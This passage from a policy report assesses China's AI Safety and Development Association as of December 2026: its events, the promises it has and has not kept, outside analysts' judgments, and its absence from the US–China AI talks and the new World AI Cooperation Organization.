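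Yao opened the dialogue with three categories of risk: misuse, loss of control over systems that work on long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", presumably a weakening of people's ability to think. He also described a Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and automating the evaluation of frontier models. Xue Lan spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities, and Xu Wei, also of Tsinghua, about safety benchmarks. A researcher from the lab presented its maturity model. In the open discussion, participants discussed whether countries could recognise one another's standards and what role AI safety institutes should play.

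These subjects were more technical than those of the Paris launch. Mutual recognition would be valuable because a developer could test a model once and have several countries accept the result. But I-AIIG reports no agreement, joint project or published document from the evening. Its account ends with general plans for the network to "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation", promote standards and strengthen exchanges with institutes abroad. The research that speakers described belonged to Tsinghua and the lab.

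The dialogue is the network's most recent documented activity as of early December 2026.

### Testing and international membership

There is no public evidence that CnAISDA has tested a model in its own name. AI Frontiers wrote in October 2025 that the network was not yet set up for significant independent work. The reports on its 2026 events do not describe any such tests.

The network's members do test models, and the lab is only one of them. CAICT and more than 30 partners run a safety benchmark with over a million test items and more than 20 attack methods. It first covered prohibited content, data security and social ethics, and CAICT added a category for frontier risks in 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT published an evaluation of coding models that November. In 2026 CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for a new batch of assessments, according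 to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. Companies can presumably choose not to register, whereas an evaluator with legal powers could require them to take part.

As far as the public record shows, CnAISDA has not joined the international network of institutes or taken part in its joint tests. When CnAISDA was launched, DigiChina called China's role in such tests uncertain. CnAISDA still did not claim membership in its July 2026 description of itself.

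Some members have closer technical links abroad. BAAI has worked with Singapore on red-teaming. The lab used Inspect, the UK institute's evaluation software, in its own tests, which shows a shared method but not necessarily cooperation, because anyone can use Inspect without the institute's involvement.

Zeng Yi, a member of CnAISDA, also helped to start a research network of the kind that the fifth Paris proposal called for. In 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge chaired the inauguration of the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net, 2025). This network was launched at a conference of the Alliance of International Science Organizations and has no formal connection to CnAISDA.

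### Which promises has it kept?

The table includes only what the network did in its own name or, for the company pledges, what CAICT did as the body in charge. Work marked "Not publicly shown" may have taken place in private, as it did at the closed-door dialogue.

| Promise | Status in December 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hold international discussions on shared AI risks | Done | Events in Paris in 2025 and at WAIC in 2025 and 2026 |
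| Represent China in dialogue with foreign institutes | Partly done | Foreign experts and officials attended, but I-AIIG names no institute as a partner |
| Disclose how companies carry out their pledges | Partly done | 18 companies, 43 mostly generic practices |
| Verify the pledges through testing | Not publicly shown | CAICT still treated this as future work in January 2026 |
| Help set red lines and early-warning thresholds | Not publicly shown | The lab published its own |
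| Cooperate against criminal and terrorist misuse | Not publicly shown | No known project |
| Support research networks and expert panels on risk | Not publicly shown | AIR Net is separate |
| Help developing countries test and govern AI | Not publicly shown | No known programme or platform |
| Advance research on evaluating frontier models | Not publicly shown | Members publish such research under their own names |

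## How do outside analysts judge the network?

Outside analysts broadly agree that CnAISDA gives China a voice in international talks about frontier AI and does little at home, but they disagree about how much that matters. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment see the network as a victory for Chinese experts who fear catastrophic risks, while sceptics doubt that those experts can change what the Communist Party and its ministries do. In 2026 two larger diplomatic projects, the US–China talks on AI and a new intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai, went ahead, and the network had no known role in either.

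### The Carnegie Endowment's account

The most detailed assessment is still the June 2025 paper by Singer and colleagues, who conducted interviews and surveyed hundreds of Chinese-language media and Party documents. Their main claims are that the network mainly represents China abroad, that its form lets the government avoid choosing one winner among rival institutions, and that any real effect will probably come through its members and experts.

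The claim about representation has held up well, since all the network's known events have been discussions with foreign guests. The claim about its form is harder to confirm because it concerns the government's intentions. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes the same loose structure as a sign that Chinese research institutions lacked unified leadership on AI safety, and that the government either had not settled on an approach or preferred to leave things as they were. Singer and colleagues see the structure as usefully flexible. Both interpretations fit what has happened since.

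The claim about members and experts is the hardest to test, because it can't be disproved if every success by a member counts as an effect of the network. Singer and colleagues explain that Chinese academics often advise senior leaders, so a prominent role abroad could give them more influence at home. Zhou Bowen's appointment in 2026 to chair TC260's working group on AI safety, with CAICT's Wei Kai as a vice-chair, fits this explanation. But both already held senior posts, and nothing shows that the network helped them get the new ones.

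### Two motives

Singer and colleagues think that the experts and the leadership support the network for different reasons. The experts appear genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, and they said so before the network existed, in China as well as abroad. In 2021 a science ministry advisory body that Xue Lan chaired called for AI to remain under human control at all times. At WAIC in 2024, Andrew Yao compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zeng Yi signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

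Some outside analysts argue that the leadership's support for the network probably comes mostly from a wish to take part in global talks, and they call the network a "passport" to them. The evidence for this motive is indirect, mainly that the network focused outward at a time when the government's priority was economic growth through AI.

They also found signs of concern among the Party's leaders. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's group of 24 top officials, held a study session on AI. The official account warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues suggest that the network's experts may be influencing the leadership's thinking. That is possible, but Concordia AI reports that the expert who briefed the session was Zheng Nanning. He is a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University,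 which is not a member of the network.

### The test at WAIC 2025

As an early test of the network's influence in China, Singer and colleagues proposed looking at how seriously the country's top leaders engaged with frontier safety at WAIC in July 2025 and whether concrete commitments followed.

The results were mixed. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference and said that humans should always control AI, but Concordia AI found his main messages very similar to those of his 2024 speech, given before the network existed. The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals, including shared platforms for safety tests that several countries would recognise and a global system for sharing threat information. But the conference issued the plan in its own name, and no government body publicly took responsibility for carrying it out. The most concrete result of the network's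 own session was the Commitments Framework, which made few changes to the existing company pledges.

Three months later, the same three researchers judged in AI Frontiers that the network, like China's AI safety field as a whole, had so far taken "little substantive action" on risks that could affect the whole world. They wrote that safety remained secondary to development in both domestic and foreign policy. By their own standard, WAIC produced more discussion of frontier risk but little evidence of the network's influence. That standard was also loose, because even if Li had given a much stronger speech, China's leaders could have taken up frontier safety for reasons unrelated to the network.

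The three researchers were more encouraged by the members' testing, especially Shanghai AI Laboratory's. They saw it as a sign that China could be doing substantive work on risks with global effects. They cited Jack Clark, a co-founder of the US developer Anthropic, who noted that the lab's work had moved closer to British and American evaluations in the risks it covered and the methods it used. Still, they warned against mistaking this progress for a high level of concern or action, because Chinese safety research and policy remained far less mature than their US counterparts.

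They also suggested that if the network took on domestic work, such as evaluating models, this would be stronger evidence that the leadership was focusing on frontier risks. As of December 2026, there is no public sign that the network has done so.

### Concordia AI and the independence of observers

Concordia AI judged in 2025 that the network improved China's engagement abroad, but that its domestic mandate, its ties to government and its ability to test models were open questions. That July, an official confirmed that the network had government support, which partly answered the question about ties, but the other two questions remain open.

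The network does not seem to have been a leading subject for Concordia AI in 2026. Concordia AI published 12 newsletter posts from late May to the end of October, and none of their titles mentions the network. On 14 July it announced its annual report, *State of AI Safety in China (2026)*, and two weeks later it published a special edition on WAIC, whose title refers to President Xi Jinping and cybersecurity. Other titles concern the US–China talks, open-weight models and new governance rules. Titles are only a rough guide to what the posts cover, but these suggest that the network had done little that was newsworthy.

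Meanwhile, Concordia AI was doing some of the work that people might expect from an AISI. It runs a platform that publishes independent evaluations of frontier models, and the network has published nothing similar. In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In an August update, it found that its risk measures had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

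Concordia AI and the Carnegie Endowment have ties to the people they assess. Concordia AI co-wrote the lab's risk framework, and its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai Consensus alongside Yao, Xue and Fu Ying. In July 2025 Concordia AI held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups, and the two Tsinghua institutes that Xue and Fu lead.

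These contacts give both organisations knowledge that few outsiders have, but also a reason to stay on good terms with the network's leaders. The organisations' criticism is therefore more persuasive than their praise. For example, Concordia AI calls the companies' safety disclosures generic, although they are part of a project run by CAICT, one of the network's members.

### The sceptics

China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, questions how much the promises of Chinese companies and scientists reveal. Scott Singer had called the similarity between the Chinese company pledges and the international ones a "surprising consensus" on safeguards. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but replies that the Party wants AI as a source of national strength, and that this goal seriously constrains individual companies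 and scientists. On this view, Yao and Zhou could be sincere and still unable to act on their concerns.

In another article, China Media Project describes Concordia AI as "well-connected" and as one of the groups that amplify China's regulations and promises. The Project wants outsiders to check those promises against what they can observe. The lab does better than the network by this standard because its test reports are public.

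The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US organisation that works on technological competition, makes a broader objection in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). It argues that the American debate is between speed and safety, while the main Chinese debate is between speed and control, meaning the Party's command over information, data and social order.

SCSP's clearest evidence is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security, where he warned that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could cause unrest. He called for stronger Party leadership and better monitoring, but not for slower development. The government also wants fast adoption, with the use of AI agents and new smart devices exceeding 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

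According to SCSP, the community concerned about frontier risks, which includes the lab, appears to have "far less institutional authority" than the security and industrial bureaucracies. CnAISDA is consistent with this assessment. Its clearest government links are with the industry ministry and the NDRC, both of which SCSP sees as favoring speed. None of its eight members belongs to the Ministry of State Security or the Cyberspace Administration, which SCSP sees as favoring control.

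But SCSP accepts that the division is not clear-cut. Zhou's working group comes under the Cyberspace Administration, whose latest governance framework recognises both loss of control and AI-related biological risks. Official policy therefore reflects concern about frontier risks, though there is no evidence that this is due to the network.

The Asia Society, a US non-profit, has assessed the network's place in government most directly. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* (2026) lists CnAISDA, seven government bodies and the military as having a stake in AI safety, but concludes that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". A foreign government that wanted to compare test results with China would have no obvious official partner.

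The Asia Society finds a similar problem in the US, where no single institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models or deciding on their release. An executive order of June 2026 began to set up a classified evaluation process focused on cyber risks, but the process is voluntary and incomplete. Because the US also lacks an empowered evaluator, China's lack of one does not by itself show that Beijing is indifferent to frontier risks.

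Chinese leaders answer doubts about their commitment to safety by pointing to law and diplomacy. At WAIC in July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi said that China was continuously improving its laws, policies and ethical principles to keep AI safe and controllable. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference was unsure whether signals such as Xi's speech would speed up technical safety research or tighten state control of the industry. Of these outcomes, only faster research would clearly strengthen the lab and the network's other technical members.

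### US restrictions and mutual distrust

In March 2025, a month after the network's launch, the US government put one of its members, BAAI, on the Entity List. US officials usually list organisations because they see ties to foreign military activity. The listing prohibits organisations under US jurisdiction from trading with BAAI or transferring technology to it. AI Frontiers notes that non-commercial contact remains legal, but that the boundary is unclear for a technical subject such as AI. An American researcher might not know, for example, whether explaining a new testing method to BAAI counts as transferring technology. Some people will probably avoid contact even where the law allows it.

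Singer and colleagues identified other obstacles in 2025. US policymakers feared that technical cooperation on safety could accidentally improve Chinese capabilities with military uses, and proposed legislation would have restricted joint AI research. The US institute's future was uncertain after its founding director resigned. The Trump administration also put AI's opportunities ahead of its dangers. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

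Some in China are distrustful too. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. A network whose main purpose is to talk to foreigners about safety could face that suspicion at home.

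### The US–China talks of 2026

Official talks resumed in 2026 despite these obstacles. The first US–China dialogue on AI, in Geneva in 2024, had achieved little, partly because the two sides sent different kinds of people. The US brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the US to lift its export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment. CnAISDA might have helped here, because its circle includes both computer scientists and experienced diplomats such as Fu.

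The US and Chinese governments agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials supported the idea. They argued that talks would serve the national interest by giving Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

In September Xi visited Washington, and the governments agreed to create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was to meet by November. The two governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, but neither agreed to slow development.

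Before the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that they agreed to establish such guardrails, but this brief item from a financial news site is weak evidence of a formal agreement. The item also reports that the US had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

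No public account of these talks gives CnAISDA a role, even though their agenda overlaps with the proposals it made in Paris.

The network's members could still become involved. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements gave no details of who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. Somebody in China would have to judge whether an incident was serious enough to report, and CAICT and the lab both have experience testing models. But they could do that work without the network, and private advice from its experts would leave no public record.

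### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has given more political support to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li proposed at WAIC in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including Foreign Minister Wang Yi for China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The next day, Xi presented the organisation to the conference as a response to the needs of developing countries. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) describes WAICO's purpose as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, and does not mention CnAISDA.

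WAICO has overtaken the network in some respects. Singer and colleagues had seen CnAISDA as a notable sign that China was willing to discuss frontier AI outside the United Nations, its usual venue. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO, too, as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Unlike the network, WAICO has member governments and a headquarters. Xi also pledged developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, and the network has no known programme for these countries.

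However, WAICO and CnAISDA have different audiences. Xinhua and China Economic Review name Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among WAICO's founders. None of the founders they name was among the ten initial members of the international network of AI safety institutes. CnAISDA's closed-door dialogue, held in Shanghai the day after Xi's speech, drew conference delegates from four of those ten, including the UK and the US.
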